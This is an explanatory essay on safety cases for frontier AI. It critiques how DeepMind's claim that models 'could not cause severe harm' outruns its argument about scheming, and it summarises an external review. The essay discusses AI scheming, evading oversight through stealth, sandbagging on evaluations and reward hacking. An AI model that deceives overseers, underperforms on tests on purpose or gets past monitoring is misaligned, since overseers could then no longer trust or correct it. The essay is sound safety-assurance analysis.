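# Matching a top-level AI safety claim to the argument behind it

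## What a top-level safety claim says and what its argument covers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, usually before a decision such as whether to build, license or deploy. Since about 2024, AI developers and government institutes have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Everything in a safety case is meant to support one sentence, the top-level claim. That claim can be broader than the argument supports, as when someone argues carefully about one way a system could do damage and then makes a top-level claim about damage in general.

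*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of a whole system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the rise of safety cases to that criticism. Under the new approach, a system counts as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The approach later spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare and self-driving cars. Practitioners mostly think it works, though Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way, and some critics think safety cases breed false assurance. The classic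 definition, which Feakins and colleagues quote, limits the safety claim to "a given application in a given operating environment".

### Claims, arguments, evidence

In the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation (CAE), a safety case is a tree. Adelard, the consultancy that developed the notation, defines a claim on its page *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. One of its examples is "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation", which covers only that phase. Subclaims are lower-level statements that support the claims above them, and evidence, such as a hardware reliability report, is at the bottom of the tree. The argument connecting a claim to the subclaims or evidence below it is the author's explanation of why they are enough to support it.

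Adelard allows authors to omit the argument where the audience will follow the step without it. This is risky for a new technology. Feakins and colleagues object to a published AI template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect them. Goal Structuring Notation, a common alternative, uses much the same tree but calls the claims "goals". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* recommends such diagrams over long prose because prose tends to hide assumptions.

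Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two veterans of software assurance, have worked CAE up into a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, set it out, a case consists of argument blocks. A block has a parent claim, one or more subclaims, and usually a side-claim, which is a statement that justifies the step itself. There are five kinds of block:

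- concretion, which replaces a vague term with a precise one;
- substitution, which carries a claim over from one object or property to another;
- decomposition, which splits a claim into parts;
- calculation, which derives one value from others;
- evidence incorporation, which ties a claim to a test, review or analysis.

In every case, the subclaims and the side-claim together should deductively entail the parent claim. If they don't, the author has to flag the step as inductive and treat it with special care.

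Decomposition shows why the side-claim matters. Suppose the parent claim is that a plant is safe, and the subclaims are that it is safe against fire, flood and loss of power. The subclaims do not entail the parent until the author adds the side-claim that nothing else could make the plant unsafe. The step is then valid, and any remaining doubt about it is a doubt about the side-claim, which a reviewer can challenge directly. A doubt specific enough to break a step if true is called a defeater.

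Claims at the bottom of the argument tree must also match their support. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a piece of evidence is from what it means. For example, "The tests reached a given level of code coverage and found no faults" is a measurement, and the author has to justify the step from it to the conclusion "The program contains no unreachable code."

None of this guarantees that the side-claims are any good. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 (IEEE, 2022), the international standard for assurance cases, which include safety cases, sets requirements for a case's structure but not for the quality of its contents. A case can conform to the standard while relying on a list that omits half the hazards.

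### What a complete claim fixes

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a trial safety case for an invented company, RobotCorp. RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people, and it wants an AI coding agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write product code. The top-level claim is that the agent, including any updates over the next three months, has less than a 1 in 10,000 probability of causing unacceptable harm in that period. The paper uses this draft case to assess whether a full one would be worth paying for, but the claim is a good example because it is unusually explicit. A complete claim specifies six things.

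- The harm, and how bad it has to be. For RobotCorp, "unacceptable harm" means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Buhl and colleagues give a sample threshold for frontier AI that counts only events with 1,000 or more deaths. A system could pass that test comfortably and fail RobotCorp's.
- The pathways, meaning the routes by which the system could lead to the harm. A user might misuse it, an operator might make a mistake with it, or the system might scheme, which is to say knowingly and covertly pursue aims its developer did not intend. RobotCorp's claim names no pathway, so it covers all of them.
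- The system. RobotCorp's is a particular combination of model version, scaffold (the software that turns a model into an agent) and permissions.
- The setting. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue that talk of safety makes sense only for a system together with its environment, because that is where the hazards are. They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and never certifies software separately.
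- The period. RobotCorp's is three months, although the definition of harm runs over the whole life of the robots that contain the agent's code. The two fit together only if the three months limit when the agent acts, and the damage may come later. A careful author would say which.
- The strength of the assertion. "Could not cause", "will almost certainly not cause" and "has less than a 1 in 10,000 probability of causing" are three different claims about the same harm.

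Existing guidance covers most of this list. Under the heading of scope, Buhl and colleagues ask for the system, the deployment context, the changes the case allows for, the period and the assumptions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of RobotCorp's inventors, applies a similar checklist to Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers looked for a definition of the harm, a description of the system and its environment, and a period of validity. They hold that an outsider cannot review a case until the developer has fully defined the safety property the case is meant to establish.

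Pathways to harm are the part of a claim most easily left out. Buhl and colleagues do not list them under scope; the closest they come is under objectives, where they allow that an early safety case might address only a few key risk domains. A missing pathway is also harder to notice than a missing date or system name, because the claim still looks complete without it. Readers will take "The system could not cause severe harm" to mean by any route, because that is what the sentence means. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a taxonomy of the elements of AI safety cases, distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under stated constraints. An author who intends the second kind but omits the constraint has made the first kind.

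### The scope gap

Suppose an engineer's report on a bridge has the headline "This bridge will not collapse", with three subclaims under it: the strongest wind expected at the site in the next hundred years is 160 kilometres an hour, the deck and cables can take twice the load of such a wind, and wind-tunnel tests produced no dangerous oscillation. Even if all three are true and the evidence for them is excellent, the headline is unsupported, because they only cover wind. The bridge could also collapse if a flood scoured the riverbed from under the piers, a ship hit one of them, or the steel cracked from fatigue, and better wind data would not rule out any of these.

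Let P be the set of pathways that the top-level claim covers, and S the set that the argument covers. The claim is that no pathway in P leads to the harm, but the argument shows, at best, that no pathway in S does. To get from the argument to the claim, the author needs a side-claim that everything in P is also in S. If S is only part of P, the side-claim is false, and the author has asserted safety for the rest of P without giving any reason to believe it. This remainder, R, is the scope gap. In the bridge example, S contains wind, and R contains floods, ships, fatigue and any other causes of collapse.

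A safety claim can also be broader than its argument in other ways. An author may argue about one model version but claim safety for its successors, or argue about use inside one company but claim safety for use anywhere.

Probabilities make the gap look smaller than it is. The overall probability of harm is at most the probability of harm through S plus the probability of harm through R. A very strong wind argument might limit the first term to one in a million, but it doesn't limit the second, which could be anything up to 1. So the case as written supports no useful figure for the probability of collapse, and it still wouldn't if the limit on wind were tightened to one in a billion.

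In RobotCorp's safety case, Barrett and colleagues divide the permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 among three branches: 1 in 20,000 for harms that involve human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 for scheming. To make the sum valid, a side-claim states that every harm scenario goes to exactly one branch, and that a scenario with several causes goes to the branch of its dominant cause.

Requiring each scenario to fall in "exactly one" branch rules out both omissions and double counting, but omissions matter much more. If a scenario fell in no branch, the sum would leave it out and the headline claim could be wrong. Double counting would only overstate the risk, which errs on the safe side. An omission could happen in mixed cases, such as when an employee with a grudge finds that the agent is willing to help. The team on the malice branch might treat this as scheming while the team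 on the scheming branch treats it as malice, so neither would count it. Barrett and colleagues record as a defeater that they have stated the assignment rule but not yet tested it on hybrid pathways.

There is also a larger gap, because Barrett and colleagues develop only the scheming branch and leave malice and mistakes to separate safety cases outside their project. If nobody wrote those cases, RobotCorp's top-level claim would cover everything while its argument covered only scheming, the same mismatch as in the bridge example. The difference is that RobotCorp's diagram shows the missing branches, with a number for each, so a board member can see which arguments are still needed.

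Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aviation suggests that accidents arise from the gap between a top-level safety claim and what its argument covers. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they write that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to an earlier step, where engineers check that the requirements deal with every hazard. Their example is the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, whose developers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. This is a sweeping history of an industry in two sentences, so readers should probably not rely on it too heavily. But if it is even roughly right, fatal accidents in a mature field have come from R, even though its engineers have been very good at proving things about S.

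### Scope is not confidence

Softening an overbroad claim does not narrow its scope. "This bridge will almost certainly not collapse" is weaker than the original claim, but it still covers every pathway in P, while the argument covers only wind.

The softer wording would be justified if the engineer had looked at floods, ships and fatigue and judged them all unlikely. That judgement would be an argument about R, and it belongs in the case, with its evidence, where a reviewer can check it. Without it, "almost certainly" suggests that someone has weighed the other pathways when nobody has. It is often more honest to make a narrow claim with no hedge, such as "This bridge will not collapse from wind", because the engineer's evidence bears on all of it. Studypedia's *Argumentation*, a handout for university students, lists a claim's limits and the author's confidence in it as separate parts of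 any argument, and says the author should state both.

"Almost certainly" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the probability of harm is low but not zero, or that harm is impossible and the author is fairly sure of it. Assurance engineers separate the probability of harm from confidence in the claim. A probability such as RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000 is part of the claim, so the case has to establish it. Confidence is how far the case justifies believing the claim, including that probability, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) treat it as a separate question in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. One can be very unsure that a risk is below 1 in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues list this uncertainty among the open defeaters to their own top-level claim, since they have neither derived the figure nor assessed how much confidence it deserves.

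### Unsupported is not false

The bridge in the example may well stand for two hundred years, and the criticism of the engineer's report doesn't imply otherwise. A critic who concluded that the bridge was dangerous would be making the engineer's mistake in reverse.

To show that the headline claim is false, a critic has to show that some pathway would bring the bridge down. The critic can show that the claim is unsupported just by naming a credible pathway that it covers and the argument does not. The pathway has to be credible because a critic can always name a remote one, such as a meteorite strike. Assurance 2.0 lets an author acknowledge a doubt like that as a residual risk, provided the author has assessed it and found it negligible. A sentence or two may be enough for a meteorite, but not for floods under a river bridge.

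Under the convention that Buhl and colleagues describe, a reviewer can send a case back on the weaker criticism alone, which is that the argument leaves out a pathway to harm. The developer has to show that the system is safe, so a pathway with no argument behind it counts against approval even if it later turns out to be harmless. This criticism is easy to make, and developers may find it unfair to have a case sent back over a harm that nobody has shown to be likely. But a regulator who finds such a scope gap still has no basis for approving the system, despite having learned nothing new about how dangerous it is.

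## The claim that a model "could not cause severe harm" and its external review

A Google DeepMind safety case has the same kind of mismatch as the bridge report, and outside reviewers have examined it in detail. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, May 2025) proposed tests for two capabilities that they think a model needs to scheme successfully. They used the results to argue that current models cannot cause severe harm by scheming. However, the top-level claim in their diagram is "AI model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which does not mention scheming.

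### The argument as a tree

Phuong and colleagues make an inability argument, meaning they try to show that the model lacks the capability to do the harm. They distinguish this from a control argument, in which the model can scheme but safeguards stop it from doing harm, and from an alignment argument, in which the model could do harm but its developer can trust it not to. An inability argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to determine the model's goals.

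The two capabilities are stealth, which is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and situational awareness, which is the ability to work out facts about oneself and one's circumstances and use them in pursuit of a goal. The argument has this shape:

- The model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.
  - To cause severe harm, an AI needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. The support for this is threat modelling, which means reasoning through how an AI could do the harm.
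  - The model does not have both. Either of these would be enough to establish that:
    - it lacks top human-level stealth;
    - it lacks basic situational awareness.

The most capable models passed 2 of the 5 stealth evaluations and 3 of the 11 situational awareness evaluations. The safety case fails only if a model passes at least 80% of both sets.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that a model needs both situational awareness and stealth to cause severe harm. The need for situational awareness is fairly intuitive, since an AI has to understand its situation to choose a plan that will work in it. The claim about stealth is based on an analogy with employees. Phuong and colleagues expect any deployment of an advanced model to come with default oversight, meaning checks like the ones companies already apply to staff, such as code review and security monitoring. They write that this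 kind of oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. If the oversight of AI systems is at least as strong, and AI systems resemble humans in the relevant ways, then an AI would need top human-level stealth to get past it, which they set at the 95th percentile of human ability. They intend the case to hold with this oversight alone, without safeguards designed specifically for AI, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning.

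The top step of the tree is valid as drawn, so a reviewer who checked only that step would find nothing wrong. The step's premise is that causing severe harm requires both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. The finding is that the model lacks at least one of these, and it follows that the model cannot cause severe harm.

The gap is one level lower, between the premise and the threat modelling beneath it. The premise covers severe harm of every kind, but the threat modelling is about an AI that pursues its own aims while trying to look trustworthy. At best, that reasoning supports the narrower premise that severe harm *through scheming* requires both T and A. From this premise, the argument shows only that the model cannot cause severe harm through scheming. The headline claim also requires that any severe harm from the model would have to come through scheming. The paper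 gives no argument for this, and its introduction seems to contradict it by stating that models with dangerous capabilities could cause harm through misuse by bad actors as well as through misalignment.

### One claim in six wordings

Phuong and colleagues state their conclusion several times, and the versions differ in more than style. These are all from the text in the conference proceedings:

| Where | Wording | Harm covered | Pathway named | Strength |
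|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram | "AI model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" | Severe | None | Impossible |
| Sentence introducing the "top level claim" | "an AI could not cause harm even if it was misaligned" | Any | None | Impossible |
| Opening of the safety case | "not capable of causing severe harm via scheming" | Severe | Scheming | Impossible, under stated assumptions |
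| Abstract | "almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm via scheming in real deployment" | Severe | Scheming | Almost certain |
| Overview of results | "do not pose severe risks from scheming" | Severe | Scheming | Flat denial |
| Conclusion | "insufficient to pose meaningful risk" | Any meaningful risk | None | Flat denial |

The abstract fits the argument best because it includes the pathway and a hedge, although "real deployment" is wider than the internal deployment that the reviewers took the case to be about. The diagram has neither. In a safety case, the sentence at the top of the tree should fit the argument best, because a busy decision-maker is most likely to read that sentence.

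The second wording omits "severe", probably by mistake, but the omission greatly changes the claim. Phuong and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that the most capable models show "enough stealth for simple sabotage". Simple sabotage is a harm, so the claim without "severe" is hard to reconcile with their findings.

Calling the diagram shorthand is a weaker defence of a top-level claim than of a figure in a research paper, because people quote top-level claims without the caption. The defence is reasonable for the figure, since its caption mentions scheming and anyone who reads the whole paper will understand what was meant.

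The reviewers worked from a fuller diagram, in which the claim was about "AI model X in deployment Y". From those placeholders, a reader can at least see that a system and a setting need to be filled in. The overview diagram in the proceedings has no placeholders, so a reader could take its claim to be about AI models in general.

### What "even if it was misaligned" covers

Adding "even if it was misaligned" to the claim that a model "could not cause severe harm" makes the claim broader. It now means that the model could not cause severe harm whether or not it was misaligned, with misalignment treated as the harder case.

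Read literally, the claim covers aligned models, meaning models that have only the aims their developer intended. An aligned model could still contribute to severe harm if a criminal used it to plan an attack, if an engineer gave it access to the wrong system, or if it made a mistake in software that millions of people rely on. None of these cases involves the model concealing anything, so a finding that it is bad at concealment provides little reassurance about them. DeepMind addresses misuse in other parts of its safety framework, but readers wouldn't know that from the headline.

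An inability argument assumes the worst about a model's aims, and the phrase "even if it was misaligned" is presumably there to make that assumption explicit. But the phrase doesn't specify how the harm would come about.

Even if the claim is read more charitably, as being about misaligned models only, it is too broad. Misalignment includes goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns an unintended goal in training and pursues it in new situations, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developer wanted. Neither requires a plan to deceive. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers observe that DeepMind cites two works for the view that severe harm requires situational awareness. One of these, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, also describes reward hacking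 and goal misgeneralisation as failures that do not require situational awareness. Phuong and colleagues use its discussion of deception but omit these other failures.

The reviewers interpret the scope of the headline claim in two different ways. In one appendix they take it to mean, in essence, that the model cannot cause severe harm at all, while in another they take it to cover every pathway related to misalignment. Since they spent three months on the case and still read its main claim in two ways, the claim probably needs rewording.

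### How the review worked

The review came out in April 2026. Six people, most of them from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, each worked on it about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Some had not worked on safety cases before. The team used Assurance 2.0, and Robin Bloomfield, one of the method's two developers, co-wrote the paper.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. Mary Phuong, the safety case's lead author, explained the intended meaning of the top-level claim before the project started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents.

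Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that they would not all settle on the same ones. The team then checked the scope of the claim, sketched a model of the deployed system, and analysed pathways to harm themselves. Two reviewers went through the argument claim by claim, taking one branch each and then criticising each other's work. Throughout, the team tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they borrowed from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to counter the authors' confirmation bias. They also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision. Both choices make the review harsher than an ordinary peer review, which matters when counting its objections.

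The reviewers first had to decide what "severe harm" meant, because Phuong and colleagues do not define it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, describes severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity. It excludes harms that happen regularly, such as fatal car crashes, includes human extinction, and leaves everything in between for society to judge. The reviewers respond that until society reaches a consensus, DeepMind has to specify the scale of harm its safety case covers. For their review, they used a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, from a single incident. They based it on New York's RAISE Act and a scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority.

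The reviewers found other parts of the claim equally unclear. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and surrounding software. "Internal deployment" might mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. The difference matters because the same error would do far more damage in a system that billions of people use.

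The reviewers also praise the case as unusually explicit about its structure and weak points compared with most public justifications for deploying frontier models, and they attribute its shortcomings to the state of the field. They could do their work only because DeepMind had published a case clear enough to criticise. Developers who release vaguer documents get less of this criticism, which creates a perverse incentive to be vague, and the reviewers worry that publishing their critique could discourage future disclosure.

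### Defeater D1-1

The reviewers list twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. D1-1, the first defeater against the claim at the top of the tree, was not among those ten. It is that the claim is "broader than the argument and evidence appear to support". The paper's reasoning concerns severe harm through scheming in a particular internal-deployment setting, and the top-level claim does not state that limitation.

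The reviewers recommend one of two remedies:

- narrow the top-level claim so that it explicitly states the mechanism and the scope;
- add further argument blocks that cover the additional pathways implied by the broader wording.

In the terms of the previous section, the first remedy shrinks P, the pathways that the claim covers, to match S, the pathways that the argument covers. The second enlarges S to match P. Either would close the gap, but the first would take an afternoon of editing, while the second would require writing arguments about misuse, mistakes and every other pathway that the claim covers.

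Narrowing the claim would deal with D1-1 but leave most of the other defeaters in place, because they apply to the argument about scheming itself. For example, the software around a model may supply information the model would otherwise have to work out, so the model could be dangerous with less situational awareness than the safety case assumes. DeepMind's list includes the possibilities that an AI acts too fast for its overseers, that it is superhuman at one skill such as coding, and that companies find it cheaper to watch AI less closely than they watch staff.

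The test results also give the claim only limited support. The reviewers judged them moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model they focused on, lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's particular tasks, and weak evidence that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They judged the evidence on situational awareness similarly. These judgements are qualitative, and the two members who made them found the exercise useful but the outputs "not directly useful". Phuong and colleagues also acknowledge that they took no measures against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

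Some of the reviewers' objections would defeat almost any case of this type. They argue that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate such a figure only by testing a system from the outside. If that is the right standard, no developer can make an adequate inability case from behavioural tests, however carefully it words the top-level claim. D1-1 doesn't depend on that standard. A reader who thinks DeepMind's tests are excellent should still accept it, because the tests provide evidence only about scheming.

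### Whether ordinary oversight could justify the broad claim

The reviewers believe DeepMind made the headline claim broad on purpose, assuming that oversight mechanisms would prevent severe harm whether or not the AI was aligned and whether or not it was scheming. They don't think the breadth came from careless drafting, though that would be the simplest explanation. They give no source for their view, but it would fit with the clarification they received from Phuong.

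There is some reason to think that an argument that handles scheming, as the worst case, also handles the other cases. A scheming model is the hardest kind to catch because it is trying to avoid detection. If code review and security monitoring can stop a model that hides its sabotage, they should also stop one that makes mistakes without hiding them.

But scheming is the worst case only for concealment, and oversight can fail for other reasons. A reviewer may see a change and not realise it is dangerous, perhaps because the reviewer and the author share a mistaken belief about how the system works. The damage may also happen faster than anyone can react. A model that hides nothing is easier to catch than a schemer when someone knows what to look for and has time to act, but neither is guaranteed.

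Misuse is an even harder case. Phuong and colleagues describe default oversight as working like an employer watching an employee. When a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, the person directing the work has the harmful aim, and the model may be doing exactly what it was told. Similarly, one of the reviewers' defeaters is that a model could cause harm without hiding its intentions if the humans around it were willing to go along with it. Other checks might catch the human, but how well they do so doesn't depend on how stealthy the model is.

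The defence also changes the type of argument. If oversight prevents severe harm whatever its cause, the case depends on the model's inability only for the scheming pathway. For every other pathway, it becomes a control argument, which relies on safeguards. The review team recorded a confusion between inability and control among its initial doubts. A control argument needs evidence that the controls work, and the reviewers found none.

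In the fuller diagram, the relevant claim is "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", and its evidence is labelled "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers looked for the examples and for formal threat modelling and found neither. The closest they found was the short passage about employees, which they call an intuitive analogy. They add that the analogy assumes that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that companies will watch AI at least as closely as people, and that AI resembles people in the ways that matter to an overseer. DeepMind's own defeaters cast doubt on the last two assumptions.

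The claim in the diagram is also broader than the one in the text. The text states that oversight has stopped *all but the most skilled* humans from *sabotaging or taking over the company*. The diagram drops the exception for skilled people and replaces deliberate sabotage with severe harm in general. The headline, three levels up, widens the claim in the same way. The widening in the diagram determines what the reviewers' counter-examples can prove.

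Saying that the headline claim was meant to be broad explains why it is broad but doesn't support it. If DeepMind believes that ordinary oversight stops severe harm from any cause, it could add that claim to the tree, with its own evidence, and reviewers could then test it.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers searched for severe harms that had occurred under ordinary oversight without exceptional stealth. They consider two cases especially clear. On 19 July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems around the world. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. They argue that access to a privileged operational pathway and the failure of ordinary controls were what mattered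 in both cases.

Knight Capital's loss was large, but it does not meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm. It was less than half of their $1 billion threshold, and they report no deaths or injuries. They could have fixed this inconsistency by lowering the threshold or dropping the example.

The CrowdStrike outage does meet the threshold. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. Their source is a news item whose headline gives the potential UK cost as "up to £2.3bn", so the estimate is a projection. Still, the outage would miss the threshold only if worldwide losses were far smaller than the projection for the UK. DeepMind could still object that a computer outage does not "significantly harm humanity", in the phrase of Shah and colleagues. Nobody can settle that objection because DeepMind has not set a threshold of its own, which illustrates why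 the reviewers wanted one.

A more serious difficulty is that both incidents were accidents, and nobody at either company was trying to hide the damage. Whether this matters depends on which version of DeepMind's premise one is testing.

The CrowdStrike incident is a straightforward counter-example to the version of the claim in the diagram, that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. That version covers harm whether or not it was intended, and people under default oversight did cause severe harm, at least by the reviewers' threshold. The incident shows very little about the version in the text, that oversight stops all but the most skilled *saboteurs*, because it did not involve sabotage.

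The reviewers go further and conclude that the examples weaken the inference that a misaligned AI would need top human-level stealth. The examples do weaken it somewhat, because ordinary controls that miss an accidental destructive change might also miss the same change made on purpose. But accidents are poor evidence of how much skill sabotage takes. Companies make an enormous number of software changes, and the disasters are the few bad ones that slipped past every check, whereas a saboteur has to produce such a change on demand.

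The reviewers had a better third example in the Société Générale case, but they mention it only briefly in an appendix and class it with the accidents. A trader at the French bank built up unauthorised positions and concealed them, costing the bank billions of euros. This was deliberate deception by an insider under ordinary oversight, and the losses exceeded the $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could answer that the trader was among the "most skilled" humans, for whom its premise already makes an exception. But that answer would work for every insider who ever succeeded, unless someone could measure the insider's skill separately from the success.

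If DeepMind intended the headline to cover severe harm from any cause, it cannot dismiss CrowdStrike as irrelevant. If it meant only scheming, it can, but then the headline is broader than intended and D1-1 still applies.

### Research paper or deployment argument

DeepMind could also argue that the reviewers held a research paper to the standard of a deployment decision. Phuong and colleagues call their safety case a template and say it demonstrates how one could use their evaluations. They list its limitations, including its simple argument and limited evidence, and concede that their pass marks are "somewhat arbitrary". An overbroad headline claim does less damage in a paper about methods than in a document used to approve a release.

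The reviewers could not establish which kind of document it was. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind's public summary of that model, cites the safety case, but DeepMind's framework at the time described its work on misalignment as exploratory. The paper goes beyond methods, because it also concludes that named, existing models do not pose severe risks from scheming.

DeepMind later used the argument for another model, with more careful wording. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) presents results from the same evaluations, in which the model passed 3 of 11 for situational awareness and 1 of 4 for stealth. Its premise is that a model needs both capabilities to cause severe harm through three threats: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. External testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro was substantially inclined to strategic deception in certain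 limited circumstances. DeepMind's experts concluded that, because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness, this was "very unlikely to cause severe real world harm". This conclusion concerns a particular behaviour and allows that some risk remains. DeepMind wrote it in November 2025, five months before the review came out, so the published critique did not prompt this wording, which is close to what the argument supports.

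The same report partly weakens and partly supports the research defence. The argument is no longer purely academic, because it appears in a document that explains why Google DeepMind considered a model acceptable to deploy. But Google DeepMind also says it sets no explicit risk acceptance criteria for these evaluations because the research is at an early stage. It regards its tests of AI research ability as the more mature way to manage misalignment risk.

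Google DeepMind has since made this approach a more formal part of its policy. The 17 April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches it, DeepMind will periodically assess the residual risk from misalignment. If a model reaches none of the levels in the framework, DeepMind deems its risk acceptable because it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to significant or severe risk scenarios. This is an inability argument tied to a release decision, so it would be much harder to excuse the safety case as only research.

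The framework appeared a few days before the review, so it cannot be a response to the published review, although DeepMind may have seen a draft. DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. Phuong and colleagues published their paper in the conference proceedings on 15 July 2026, almost three months after the review. The abstract still has "almost certainly incapable" and "via scheming", and the diagram still has neither phrase. The text may have been final before the review came out, in which case the unchanged wording is no evidence of whether DeepMind accepts D1-1.

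## How a safety claim comes to say more than its argument

DeepMind's reviewers believed the company made its headline claim broad on purpose, but a claim can also become broader than its argument unintentionally. An author may drop a qualifier when turning text into a diagram, copy an old template, or start with a test and draw too broad a conclusion from it. The reader may take "safe" to mean more than the author intended. Authors who already believe the system is safe, or who gain from saying so, are unlikely to notice that the claim is too broad.

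### Fallacies in three industrial safety cases

The problem is older than AI safety cases. In the mid-2000s, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, tested a suspicion from their earlier work on accidents, which was that faulty reasoning is common in safety arguments. They found eight publicly available arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow:

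- a plan by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft;
- a proposal to store radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a Swiss rock formation whose stability the authors argued for over ten million years;
- a preliminary study for a single safety case covering the airspace of all EUROCONTROL's member states.

Two reviewers independently read each case, marked the reasoning that looked faulty, and then agreed on a joint list. They counted 29 fallacies in the first case, 2 in the second and 14 in the third. For the two aviation cases, they read only the argument diagrams, which were nine and two pages long.

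Sixteen of the 29 fallacies are instances of "using the wrong reasons", and all but one of those concern a single inference that the argument repeats. Counting that inference once leaves 15 distinct fallacies. A typical problem was evidence that did not bear on the claim directly above it. For example, the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid had four premises, and only one was about validity. The other three were that someone had specified various parts of the training, which could also be true of a bad training programme.

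The airspace study made the top-level claim that "the airspace is safe" and gave two arguments for it, one of which went through the airspace area by area. Neither argument considered what happens between areas, for example when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next area. Controllers could follow the rules within every area and still break them at the boundaries. Both reviewers caught this scope gap.

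From this exercise and five existing lists of fallacies, Greenwell and colleagues built a taxonomy of 33 fallacies in eight categories. Several of its entries describe a conclusion wider than its support:

- fallacious composition, which means inferring that a system has a property because its parts do, without considering how the parts interact (the mistake in the airspace study);
- anecdotal arguments, a whole category, in which the author shows that a claim holds in some circumstances but not that it holds generally;
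- omission of key evidence, where an otherwise complete argument lacks something it needs;
- unrepresentative samples and samples that are too small;
- arguing from ignorance, which means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it.

The paper's example of arguing from ignorance is an author who claims that the list of credible hazards is complete because nothing suggests there are others. A decomposition depends on the side-claim that its list is complete. Greenwell and colleagues would accept that claim from an author who had searched thoroughly for other hazards and found none.

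The two labels that best fit an overbroad claim are not in the final list of fallacies. In the first EUROCONTROL case, one reviewer found three instances of "drawing the wrong conclusion" and four of "hasty inductive generalization", which means offering too little evidence for a claim. Greenwell and colleagues left out "hasty inductive generalization" because its definition would cover most of the other fallacies. They put "drawing the wrong conclusion" in a group they considered unlikely to appear in safety arguments, even though the reviewer had found three instances.

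The other reviewer reported none of those seven. Across the two aviation cases, only 8 of the 43 fallacies on the joint lists were caught by both reviewers. Some of that disagreement arose because one reviewer stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times. Still, overreach seems hard to spot, or at least hard to agree on, even for people who are looking for it.

Three cases are enough to show that serious organisations publish safety arguments with conclusions wider than their support. They don't show how often this happens, because Greenwell and colleagues chose the cases for readability, two of the three were preliminary, and the reviewers expected to find fallacies. The counts also vary too widely, from 2 to 29, for an average to mean much. They don't show that any of the systems was dangerous, which the reviewers did not try to assess.

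### Diagrams and templates

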